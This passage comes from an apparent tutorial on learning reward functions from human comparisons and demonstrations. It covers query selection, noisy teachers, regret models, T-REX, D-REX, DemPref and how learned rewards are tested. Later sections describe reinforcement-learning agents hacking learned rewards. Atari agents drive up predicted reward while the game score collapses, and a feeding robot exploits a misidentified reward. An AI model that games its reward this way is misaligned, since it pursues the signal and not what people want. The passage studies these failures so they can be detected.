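A learner gets more information per question from longer clips, but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and that for longer clips the time to judge grew roughly in line with length. They used the shortest clips for which judging time grew this way, about 1.5 seconds in the robotics tasks. Comparing single frames would have required many more answers for the same result. PEBBLE also learned better from longer segments than from single steps.

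Comparisons leave the reward partly undetermined. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes their totals equally and does not change the predicted answer. The usual remedy is to shift the learned reward so that it averages zero. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm for learning from comparisons with the same theoretical guarantee on the amount of data as learning from a score for each whole trajectory. Because comparisons give information only about differences, the algorithm includes a safeguard against overestimating the best achievable value.

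A larger reward scale implies that the person's answers are more consistent, as it did for the demonstrator's choices in the maximum-entropy model. If we double both of the robot's weights, the chance of preferring X becomes 0.73 at c = 1.5 and 0.05 at c = 3.5, and the answer "Y" favours c = 3.5 over c = 1.5 by 3.5 to 1 instead of 2.2 to 1. Fixing the weight on deliveries at 1 was harmless for comparing policies, but here it also assumes how noisy the person's answers are, so it is safer to fit both weights.

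A person can also press the wrong key, however different the clips are. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is random. Every predicted probability then lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so no single answer can change the odds between two reward functions by more than a factor of 19.

Asking people for scores instead of comparisons would settle the scale of the reward, but the same researchers found that people's scores were much less consistent than their comparisons. On the robotics tasks, scores worked less well than comparisons even when a scripted teacher reported the exact total reward for each clip. The researchers suggest that the totals vary too widely to be easy to predict. On Atari, neither scores nor comparisons were consistently better.

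They collected a quarter of the robotics answers before training began, then asked less and less often, reaching half the initial rate after two million steps. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared falling, constant and rising rates in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, with the same total number of questions, and found no big gain from varying the rate. Continuing to ask questions during training matters more, as the endless Pong rallies described earlier show.

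### Which pairs to ask about

The simplest method is to pick pairs at random, but many of the resulting questions have answers that are of little use. Other methods choose pairs based on an estimate of how useful the answer will be.

Christiano and colleagues (2017) used ensemble disagreement to choose which pairs to show people. They fitted three reward networks, each to a random resample of people's earlier answers. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which the networks' predictions differed most.

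Volume removal maintains a sample of plausible weight vectors and looks for the question whose answer should eliminate the most of them. *APReL* (2021), a software library for such methods, traces its use here to Sadigh and colleagues (2017), who assumed a linear reward. Let p̄ be the predicted probability of the answer "first clip", averaged over the sample. The method then maximizes

1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)².

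According to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), this objective is submodular, which roughly means that a question adds less when it is asked later. Choosing one question at a time therefore cannot do too much worse than planning the whole sequence.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out a flaw. The formula is largest when p̄ = 0.5, and two identical clips give exactly that. They propose maximizing information gain instead,

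H(p̄) − average of H(p),

where p is the prediction of one weight vector and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, given their actual weights. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, so the learner can't predict the answer but the person finds it easy to give.

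In the robot example, suppose c is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3.5, and there is another clip, V, with 6 deliveries and 2 near-collisions.

| Pair | Chance of preferring the first clip, c = 1.5 | Same, c = 3.5 | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y and a copy of Y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| X and Y | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.15 bits |
| V and Y | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.47 bits |

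Volume removal ranks the useless question equal to the best one and above the pair X and Y. Information gain ranks the best question first, the pair X and Y second, and the useless question last. Ensemble disagreement would give the same order if the two values of c represented two ensemble members.

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain on four simulated tasks with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Information gain learned faster on all four, and the simulated users made fewer errors when answering its questions. These users followed the same choice model that the method uses to judge difficulty, so the result may overstate its advantage. A better test is their study with real people, which had 15 participants on two simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which method had produced them.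 Participants rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks and preferred the resulting behaviour on the two simulated ones. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage, though in the same environments.

Information gain also provides a rule for when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty, measured in the same units as information, the learner should stop once the best available question's penalty exceeds its information gain. Further questions can't make up the loss. Because answers overlap, several questions together give at most the sum of the information each would give alone, and none of them is worth more, net of its penalty, than the best one available now.

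When the reward is a neural network, there is weaker evidence that selecting which pairs to compare works better than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues found that selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement did worse than random choice on some tasks. In PEBBLE, it helped on the four-legged walker but not on two simpler tasks. B-Pref also reports that it helped on the four-legged walker, and that choosing pairs to cover as many kinds of behaviour as possible was no better than random choice and took longer.

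PEBBLE and B-Pref also tried asking about the pairs for which the current reward predicts a preference closest to 50–50. In principle this has the same flaw as volume removal, and in B-Pref the teacher declared more ties under this uncertainty-based selection. The agents still got higher returns than under random selection. For a simple task, random pairs are probably good enough.

### Making up pairs with the simulator

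The pair V and Y is three times as informative as X and Y, but someone has to find clip V first. The demonstrator averages one near-collision in ten stretches, so recordings of the demonstrator rarely contain a short clip with two. Policy A produces such clips more often, but it may not have been trained yet.

A simulator lets us search for the pair directly. If outcomes are deterministic, the starting state and the list of actions fix the whole trajectory, so choosing a question becomes an optimization over two lists of actions. The simulator turns each candidate list into a clip, and the selection formula scores the pair. Bıyık and colleagues simplify the search by generating 500,000 pairs from random actions and asking about the one that scores highest. They also explain that volume removal had worked reasonably well before because its optimizers usually got stuck at some other pair before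 they found two identical clips.

Random actions are less useful for a complicated body, since most of them just make a simulated humanoid fall over. A clip of a good stride would be more informative, but producing one requires a policy that can already walk. This is a good reason for deep-learning methods to take clips from the policy during training, and it explains why they have to alternate between training the policy and asking people to compare clips.

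When there is no simulator, a dynamics model fitted to data can generate the behaviour that people compare. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* reports that this approach produces varied comparisons safely and needs far fewer interactions with the real environment than methods without such a model.

An error in such a model does less harm when we learn a reward from comparisons than when we evaluate a policy. If a person prefers a clip with 1 delivery and no near-collisions to a clip with 6 deliveries and 2 near-collisions, that preference is evidence about c even if the real robot could never produce the second clip. The fitted line in the earlier example would still mislead anyone who used it to train or evaluate a policy.

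### Imperfect teachers

Researchers often replace the person with a script that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, because this makes experiments fast and repeatable. Real people are less reliable, so Lee and colleagues built B-Pref. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as the first benchmark for evaluating these methods consistently without expensive human answers, although B-Pref cites an earlier suite of simple diagnostic tasks.

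Its scripted teachers start from the formula

P(X preferred to Y) = exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r(X, t)) / (exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r(X, t)) + exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r(Y, t))),

where r(X, t) is the true reward at step t of clip X and H is the clip's length. A very large β gives a teacher who always picks the higher total, and β = 0 gives coin flips. When γ is below 1, the end of the clip counts for more than the beginning. The benchmark compares a perfect teacher with five others, each of which departs from it in one way:

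- a noisy teacher, with β = 1;
- a careless one, who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time;
- a short-sighted one, with γ = 0.9;
- one who declares a tie when the totals are close;
- one who skips the question when neither clip shows anything good.

PEBBLE did better than the updated 2017 method in most cases on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned well from teachers who were perfect, declared ties or skipped questions. On the four-legged walker, teachers who declared ties or skipped questions led to better results than perfect teachers. Both methods often did badly with the noisy and careless teachers, and label smoothing, a standard way to make a classifier less confident, did not help.

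The learners in B-Pref had no information about the error rate, and a slip on an easy question is very misleading, which helps explain why 10% of wrong answers does so much damage. Suppose that c is 3.5 and the person picks V over Y by accident. A learner that doesn't allow for slips will treat this as evidence of 7.4 to 1 for c = 1.5, enough to cancel two correct answers of "Y" to the question about X and Y, and part of a third. Anyone collecting real comparisons should therefore repeat some questions to estimate the error rate and include it in the model.

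B-Pref never combines these faults, and all its teachers still judge a clip by the rewards it contains. If people judge clips by something else, more careful answers will not correct the learned reward.

### Summed reward or regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips by something other than total reward. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading straight for the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the higher total, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

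Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When outcomes are deterministic,

regret(X) = V*(start) − (R(X) + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of acting optimally from a state onwards. The chance of preferring X is the logistic function of regret(Y) − regret(X). When outcomes are random, the definition becomes the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the clip's steps, so that a good decision with an unlucky result still has zero regret.

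Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward with the right optimal policies. Comparisons based on summed reward can fail to do so in three situations.

- The answers contain no noise. Suppose a gamble pays either some prize or −10, with equal chances, and refusing it pays 0. Someone who judges by outcomes ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. With noisy answers, the frequency of each answer would reveal the size of the prize.
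- Episodes can end early. If each step towards a goal costs 1, adding 2 to every step's reward leaves the predicted answers unchanged, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by making every episode the same length.
- Each clip is a single step. The answers then carry no information about how much to discount later rewards. This applies to the best-known work on fine-tuning language models from comparisons, which treats a whole response as one step.

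Fifty people made 1,812 comparisons of short drives by a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid, to test whether regret or summed reward fits people's preferences better. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answer the person gave. Regret therefore predicts better, but neither model predicts individual answers well.

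The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often when there were only about 18 to 90 answers. With about 180 or more, both models always did, though the regret model's policies were usually still slightly better. The task suited the regret model because outcomes were deterministic and participants had learned the exact payoffs beforehand. In an unfamiliar task, people may not recognize the best behaviour.

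In the robot example, the wrong model inflates the penalty. Suppose that X and Y begin in the same state, but X ends just after a fast stretch, which adds half a near-collision to what the person expects next. Someone with c = 1.2 who takes this into account will penalise X for 1.5 near-collisions, a total of 1.8. A learner that assumes summed reward counts only the one near-collision in the clip, so it estimates c as 1.8. This counts the danger twice, once in the inflated penalty and again when the near-collisions happen in the simulator. Raising c from 1.2 to 1.8 changes the best of the three policies from A to the demonstrator's.

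Regret corrects this, but it depends on V*, which brings back the control problem that comparisons had removed from the fitting step. Knox and colleagues reduce the work by preparing a set of policies in advance and estimating the expected features of each policy from every state. For any candidate weights, they then approximate V* with the value of the best policy in the set. The choice of policies limits how accurate this approximation can be, and someone still has to train those policies or estimate their features.

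The instructions also affect how people judge. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to consider only events they saw in the clip, and not how the agent had got into its situation. This pushes people towards judging by summed reward, and it is an easy precaution for anyone who plans to fit that model. Longer clips also help because they show more of the consequences. If outcomes are deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, the two models make identical predictions.

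## Using demonstrations and preferences together

A learner can use both recordings of a task and people's answers to questions about it. One that only imitates a demonstrator will rarely do much better than the demonstrator, and the demonstrator has to be able to do the task. Even a skilled demonstrator may not show what people want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites a study suggesting that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

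A person comparing two clips only has to judge which is better, but each choice conveys at most one bit of information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. They also point out that comparisons depend on what the learner does, so it learns little from them in games where random play rarely scores.

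### Imitation first, then comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues use demonstrations to get the policy to a reasonable standard and comparisons to improve it from there. Their protocol has eight steps.

1. An expert records a few episodes. For each Atari game, they had three to nine episodes from an expert game tester.
2. The policy learns to imitate the recordings. Its training loss pushes the estimated value of the expert's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin.
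3. The imitating policy plays the game, and the program cuts 500 random pairs of clips from the result. Each clip has 25 steps and lasts about 1.7 seconds.
4. An annotator compares the clips in each pair.
5. Optionally, the program pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as preferred. This adds 1,000 labels without taking any of the annotator's time.
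6. The program fits a reward network to all the labels, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
7. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, because part of its loss needs rewards and the first round had none worth using.
8. The policy trains in the game for 100,000 steps on the learned reward, the annotator labels some new pairs, and the program refits the reward. This step repeats 500 times, for 50 million steps in all.

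The demonstrations stay in the policy's memory throughout, and the imitation loss continues to apply to them.

The full schedule used 6,800 labels, about half of them in the first fifth of training. Shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. In most experiments the annotator was a script that chose the clip with the higher game score, though contractors provided the labels for some runs.

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour, the full schedule of labels takes about nine hours, while the recordings for each game total 12 to 84 minutes of play, not counting the time the tester had spent becoming good at the games. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single episode, improved performance significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

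Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration is difficult. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q*bert, the shortest label schedule with demonstrations did better than the full schedule without them. Demonstrations made no significant difference in most other games, but in Enduro they made performance worse. The tester averaged 641 points in Enduro, while agents trained without demonstrations reached about 1,600. Phasing out the imitation loss during training raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

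The paper's abstract reports that combining demonstrations and preferences beat imitation alone in seven of nine games, but its results section reports that it did so in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight. In six games the combination did better under every condition, including with the fewest labels, so six is the safest figure to quote.

In Private Eye, training on comparisons did serious damage to a good policy learned by imitation, unless the automatic labels from step 5 were included. Those labels also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout they lowered performance, because they taught the reward network to prefer the tester's play, and the tester never used the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall.

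Contractors' labels beat the script's only in Beamrider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10% of their answers, which did little harm in most games. They caused a larger problem by trying to encourage good habits. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Results with real annotators are therefore likely to be somewhat worse than the main results suggest.

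Ibarz and colleagues chose their pairs at random, because choosing them by ensemble disagreement had worked no better and had slowed the reward updates. They also found that agents persistently exploited errors in the reward only when labelling had stopped, which is a good reason to keep an annotator available until training ends.

### Ranked demonstrations

Some projects can't keep an annotator available throughout training. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) collect all the human input before training. Their method, T-REX, takes recordings that someone has ranked from worst to best and fits a reward network to give higher-ranked recordings a higher total reward.

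The loss is again Bradley–Terry, applied to short excerpts. Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs of recordings but thousands of pairs of excerpts. In each pair, the excerpt from the better recording is labelled as better. Many of these labels are wrong, because a good recording can include poor stretches. For most Atari games, T-REX therefore never compares an excerpt from a worse recording with an earlier excerpt from a better one.

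The delivery robot example shows why a ranking can reveal more than a demonstration. Perfect demonstrations put c between 4/3 and 4 but don't determine whether A or B is better. If someone ranks B above A, then 8 − 0.5c > 14 − 4c, so c is above 12/7, or about 1.7. The opposite ranking puts c between 4/3 and 12/7. Either ranking narrows the range, even though the operator wouldn't want to copy policy A or B.

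Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that a complete ranking of policies never leaves more uncertainty about a linear reward than knowing only which policy is best. They also show that seven randomly placed constraints are enough to remove 99% of the possible weight vectors. Comparisons of real recordings are not randomly placed, so they will usually remove less.

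On Atari, T-REX learned from recordings of a partly trained agent, ranked by the true score. It beat the best recording in seven of eight games and more than doubled that recording's score in four. But these demonstrators were very weak. The best Q*bert recording scored 800 points, while the tester in the Ibarz experiments averaged 89,210. T-REX's published scores are also the best of three training runs.

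T-REX scored 32,346 in Q*bert by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a repeatable trick that appears in none of the recordings. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game, so some luck was probably involved. The learned reward was also poor in Hero, where the agent scored 0 although the best recording had scored 13,235.

T-REX works fairly well with an imperfect ranking. Crowd workers compared the Atari recordings in pairs, and the majority answer agreed with the true score in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In simulated walking tasks, the demonstrating agent made its recordings at different points in its training, and ranking them in that order worked about as well in most cases as ranking them by score. If a demonstrator improves with practice, the dates of the recordings might therefore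 replace a ranking.

T-REX needs a simulator only to train the policy, which took 50 million frames in the Atari tests. (A Bayesian version, Bayesian REX, produces a distribution over rewards, which is useful for bounding a policy's value.)

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning* describes how to create a ranking automatically when nobody can rank the recordings. The method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then runs it in the simulator with increasing amounts of random noise. It labels the less noisy runs as better and passes the ranked runs to T-REX. The paper reports that D-REX can significantly outperform the demonstrator on simulated robots and Atari games.

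D-REX depends on noise making behaviour worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that in more complex domains performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. This could happen even with the delivery robot. The demonstrator drives fast on 30% of stretches, so adding noise moves the robot towards driving fast on half of them. Suppose this produces 11.3 deliveries and 1.7 near-collisions. The noisy robot is then better than the demonstrator whenever c is below about 1.9. If the true value of c is 1.5, D-REX will wrongly rank the demonstrator above the noisy robot and rule out 1.5.

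The paper also gives a condition under which the learner is certain to beat the demonstrator:

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ).

J is the value under the true reward, ‖ε‖ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the learner's feature expectations and the best policy's. With γ = 0.99 and ‖ε‖ = 0.01, the guarantee requires the demonstrator's value to be more than 2 below the best policy's, even if ε_Φ is zero. The guarantee is therefore most useful when the demonstrator is poor and the learned reward is accurate.

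### One demonstration, then questions

People who teach a physical robot can't answer thousands of questions. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan et al., 2019) introduced DemPref, a method for this situation, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* developed it further. DemPref assumes the reward is linear in known features, so it has only a few weights to learn.

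DemPref uses the demonstrations to form a rough probability distribution over the weights,

b(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·Φ),

where P(w) is the prior, Φ is the sum of the feature totals of all the demonstrations and β expresses how far to trust them. It then chooses questions by volume removal or information gain, and updates the distribution after each answer.

Demonstrations come first because they provide the same information whenever they are collected, while questions can be better targeted once some information is available. The paper states as a theorem that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with questions. The argument is straightforward for a single question, but it seems to need an extra assumption for several, because picking the best question each time doesn't always produce the best set of questions.

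In simulations, a learner given one demonstration and 10 preference questions learned as much as it did from 30 questions alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. Extra demonstrations did not always help; using three instead of one slowed learning on the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give.

Fifteen people then trained a physical arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They used DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations. They judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref overall. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. In several cases, the reward learned from demonstrations alone put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the arm never reached for the goal when the obstacle was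 closer. But participants did not find DemPref easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

DemPref's formula for b(w) leaves out the denominator that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning includes, and anyone reimplementing the method should add it. Without it, the delivery robot's demonstration always favours the smallest c, because exp(β(10 − c)) falls as c rises. The omission did little harm at the paper's β of 0.02, but it would matter more with a larger β, which gives the demonstrations more weight.

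### A common likelihood for different kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of feedback as choices. To use a piece of feedback, we need to know which options the person had and what behaviour of the robot each option corresponds to. The probability of choosing option o from a set C is then

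P(o | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(o))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(o′))),

where the sum runs over all options o′ in C, and ψ translates an option into a trajectory. If an option corresponds to several possible trajectories, r is their average reward. For a comparison, C contains the two clips. For a demonstration, it contains everything the person could have done. Switching a robot off is a choice between the robot standing still and the robot carrying on.

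If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply. Suppose the operator switches the delivery robot off when it is about to make 3 more deliveries with 2 near-collisions. With β = 1 throughout, this shutdown combines with the earlier evidence as follows.

| What the operator did | Options | Probability if c = 1.5 | Probability if c = 3.5 | Odds in favour of 3.5 |
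|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the demonstrator's policy for a day | The three policies | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Preferred clip Y to clip X | The two clips | 0.38 | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| Switched the robot off | Off, or carry on | 0.50 | 0.98 | 2.0 |

Together, the demonstration and the preferences favour c = 3.5 by about 4.5 to 1. The demonstration contributes almost nothing here, because both values of c explain it well.

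The inference can go wrong when the list of options is incomplete. If the operator stopped the robot only to let a colleague past, the calculation still treats the stop as evidence that the operator dislikes near-collisions. Each kind of feedback may also need its own β, since a person can be more careful when answering questions than when using a joystick.

The same likelihood can help decide what to ask for next. In gridworld experiments with simulated people who never made mistakes, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful at the start and comparisons later. This supports the order used by DemPref and the Atari protocol.

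For large problems, the set of everything a demonstrator could have done is too big to sum over, so *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) uses only the trajectories available. Its method, LEOPARD, ranks good demonstrations above anything the agent has done and failed ones below it, and fits these rankings together with ordinary comparisons. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes older methods of combining demonstrations and preferences for needing several training stages, or for adding an imitation loss that may conflict with the preference loss. LEOPARD avoids the separate stages by fitting all the data at once in every round.

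LEOPARD clearly outperformed two older ways of combining feedback on four simulated tasks, including one that learned from demonstrations first and then from comparisons. The feedback was synthetic, and the researchers chose the amount so that LEOPARD would do moderately well with one type alone. No mix of feedback was best on every task. Demonstrations alone worked best on two, demonstrations with comparisons on another, and a mixture of everything on the last. LEOPARD keeps ranking the demonstrations above the agent's behaviour after the agent outperforms the demonstrator, which could cause the same problem as the automatic labels in Breakout.

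### Recent work on robots

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics work on learning from preferences uses scripted teachers, because answers from people cost too much. The DemPref study is therefore valuable despite its small size, because it used answers from people.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tries to get more information from each comparison than a single overall verdict. The annotator names the qualities that matter, such as speed, smoothness or damage, and says which clip is better on each. A single reward network takes the name of a quality as input and scores behaviour on that quality. For the delivery robot, an annotator could say that clip X is better on deliveries and clip Y is better on safety. The named qualities could also reveal a feature the designer had missed. But these judgments don't determine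 c, because someone still has to decide how many deliveries are worth one near-collision.

*Imitating the Imperfect* deals with demonstrators of different ability. Its method infers how expert each part of the data is, so it needs neither a human ranking nor added noise. The paper also criticizes T-REX and D-REX for training on a fixed reward, since the agent may reach states that the demonstrations never covered.

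### Choosing a mix

The choice depends mostly on how good the demonstrations are and how long people remain available. The table applies when a simulator is available for training the policy.

| Situation | Suggested mix | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled demonstrator, difficult exploration, annotators available throughout training | Imitation, then comparisons during training; add automatic labels if the demonstrator is very good | The demonstrator's habits limit the agent |
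| People can judge the task but not do it, and exploration is easy | Comparisons only | Many hours of labelling |
| Weak or uneven recordings that someone can rank; no annotator during training | T-REX | The reward stays fixed while the policy moves away from the recordings |
| Unranked recordings of similar quality; plenty of simulator time | D-REX | Noise may not make behaviour worse |
| Few known features and one user with limited patience | DemPref, with one demonstration and 10 to 15 questions | A missing feature or a slow question generator |
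| A mixture of demonstrations, failures and comparisons | LEOPARD | Wrong assumptions about what ranks above what |

When the demonstrator may not be good enough, a sensible start is one demonstration followed by comparisons. One episode provided much of the benefit in Atari, and one demonstration helped in all three of DemPref's simulated tasks. More demonstrations are worth collecting if the policy still can't reach the situations that people need to judge.

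## Testing a learned reward before relying on it

All the methods above produce a reward that fits what people did or preferred. The usual check is to hold out some comparisons, fit the reward to the rest and count how often it predicts the held-out answers. A reward that fails needs more data or a better model, but one that passes can still produce a bad policy, because training a policy changes the behaviour that the reward has to score.

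### Why a small error can lead to a bad policy

Suppose that c is 2 and that the delivery robot's reward is a neural network fitted to the demonstrator's episodes. The network correctly subtracts 2 for each of the first two near-collisions in an episode but nothing for later ones, because the training data contains few of them. If near-collisions follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, only 8% of the demonstrator's episodes contain three or more, so the learned reward is exactly right in the other 92%.

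| Policy | True value | Value under the learned reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 8 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Policy A | 6 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| Policy B | 7 | 7.0 | below 0.1 |

Training on this reward returns policy A, the worst of the three. The error is 20 times as large under policy A as under the demonstrator, because policy A often produces episodes that are missing from the data. For example, an episode with six near-collisions is about 200 times as likely under policy A as under the demonstrator.

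A short calculation gives the general rule. Let ε be the learned reward's average absolute error per episode on the data, and let C_π be the largest ratio between an episode's probability under policy π and its probability in the data. (The same kind of ratio returns later as the importance weight.) The learned reward then misjudges the value of π by at most C_π·ε. Write V for true value, V̂ for value under the learned reward, π* for the truly best policy and π̂ for the best policy under the learned reward. Then

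V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, since π̂ is the best policy under V̂. Each of the others is at most the relevant C times ε, so

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ (C_π* + C_π̂)·ε.

The left-hand side is the regret, the value lost by trusting the learned reward. A small ε therefore guarantees a small regret only if the data cover what both policies do. Nobody knows C_π̂ before training, and training favours policies that the learned reward overrates, which tend to have a large third bracket. ε measures the error in the reward itself, whereas held-out accuracy measures only how often the preferred clip gets the higher total. A reward can therefore order every test pair correctly and still be wrong about the size of the difference.

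### Reward hacking and frozen rewards

Reward hacking means scoring high on the learned reward through behaviour that people did not want. Ibarz and colleagues looked for it in their Atari experiments, where they could use the game score as a check.

They first checked how well the reward networks fit the answers. Even a perfect prediction of a tie has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, so they compared the loss with the minimum possible given the ties. The loss was fairly close to this minimum in Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It was 50 to 100% higher in Hero, Q*bert and Seaquest, and more than four times the minimum in Enduro. Agents still played Enduro well. Points in that game accumulate continuously with speed, so the scripted annotator often preferred one of two nearly identical clips. The network missed these small differences but learned to give crashes low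 reward.

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward network from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward was still changing, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. Two of the three were among the games with the closest fit, so a low loss did not rule out this failure.

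Plots of learned against true reward were more informative. Over 1,000 steps, the two generally matched well for rewards fitted to the script's answers. Over 25 steps the match was coarser, and Ibarz and colleagues explain that an agent can exploit rewards that are slightly mistimed. Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another, since a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it does to one worth 100.

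Reward hacking is visible when predicted reward rises while actual performance falls. Outside video games there is usually no score to plot, so people have to judge clips from successive stages of training. When annotators kept labelling, these drops in performance were temporary. T-REX always trains the policy on a frozen reward, so its users should inspect the policy at several points during training.

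### Features that only accompany good behaviour

In the robot's recordings, hard braking might accompany every near-collision. A reward that penalises braking would then fit the comparisons just as well as one that penalises near-collisions. A policy trained on the braking penalty could earn a high reward by never braking.

Tien, He and colleagues studied this failure under favorable conditions in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They made 324 recordings of an expert policy with varying amounts of random noise and used every possible pair, 52,326 in all. A script labeled the preferred recording in each pair without mistakes, and the reward network received all the information that the true reward depended on.

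| Simulated task | Accuracy on unseen recordings | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, although the true reward depended on the distance between them. The robot therefore kept moving the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% for feeding but helped much less with the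 other two tasks.

A bad policy could also come from a failure of reinforcement learning. To check for this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on it and one trained on the true reward. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward was worse but scored higher, so the learned reward was wrong. But on a simulated half-cheetah with the full set of comparisons, the better policy scored higher (816 against 191), so further training might have fixed the problem. A project without the true reward can run the same test with a recording that people agree is good.

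Leaving relevant information out of the reward network's inputs can hurt performance as much as including irrelevant information. When the reward network could not observe what happened to the food, success at feeding was 4%, compared with 97% when it could. A policy that could not observe this either, but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. The reward network may therefore need inputs that the policy does not need.

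Two diagnostics can locate such faults. A saliency map shows how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. Once the feeding robot's spoon has passed the mouth, moving it further in the same direction should lower the reward, but the map showed that the reward kept rising. The other diagnostic is a classifier trained to tell the reward's training data from the new policy's behaviour. Tien and colleagues used its outputs to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence was often but not always larger for misidentified rewards, so it is better for finding unfamiliar clips than for deciding whether a reward is sound.

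The most direct test is to separate features that tended to appear together in training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin shows which they learned. For the delivery robot, people could compare a clip with hard braking and no near-collision against one with a near-collision and no braking.

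### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

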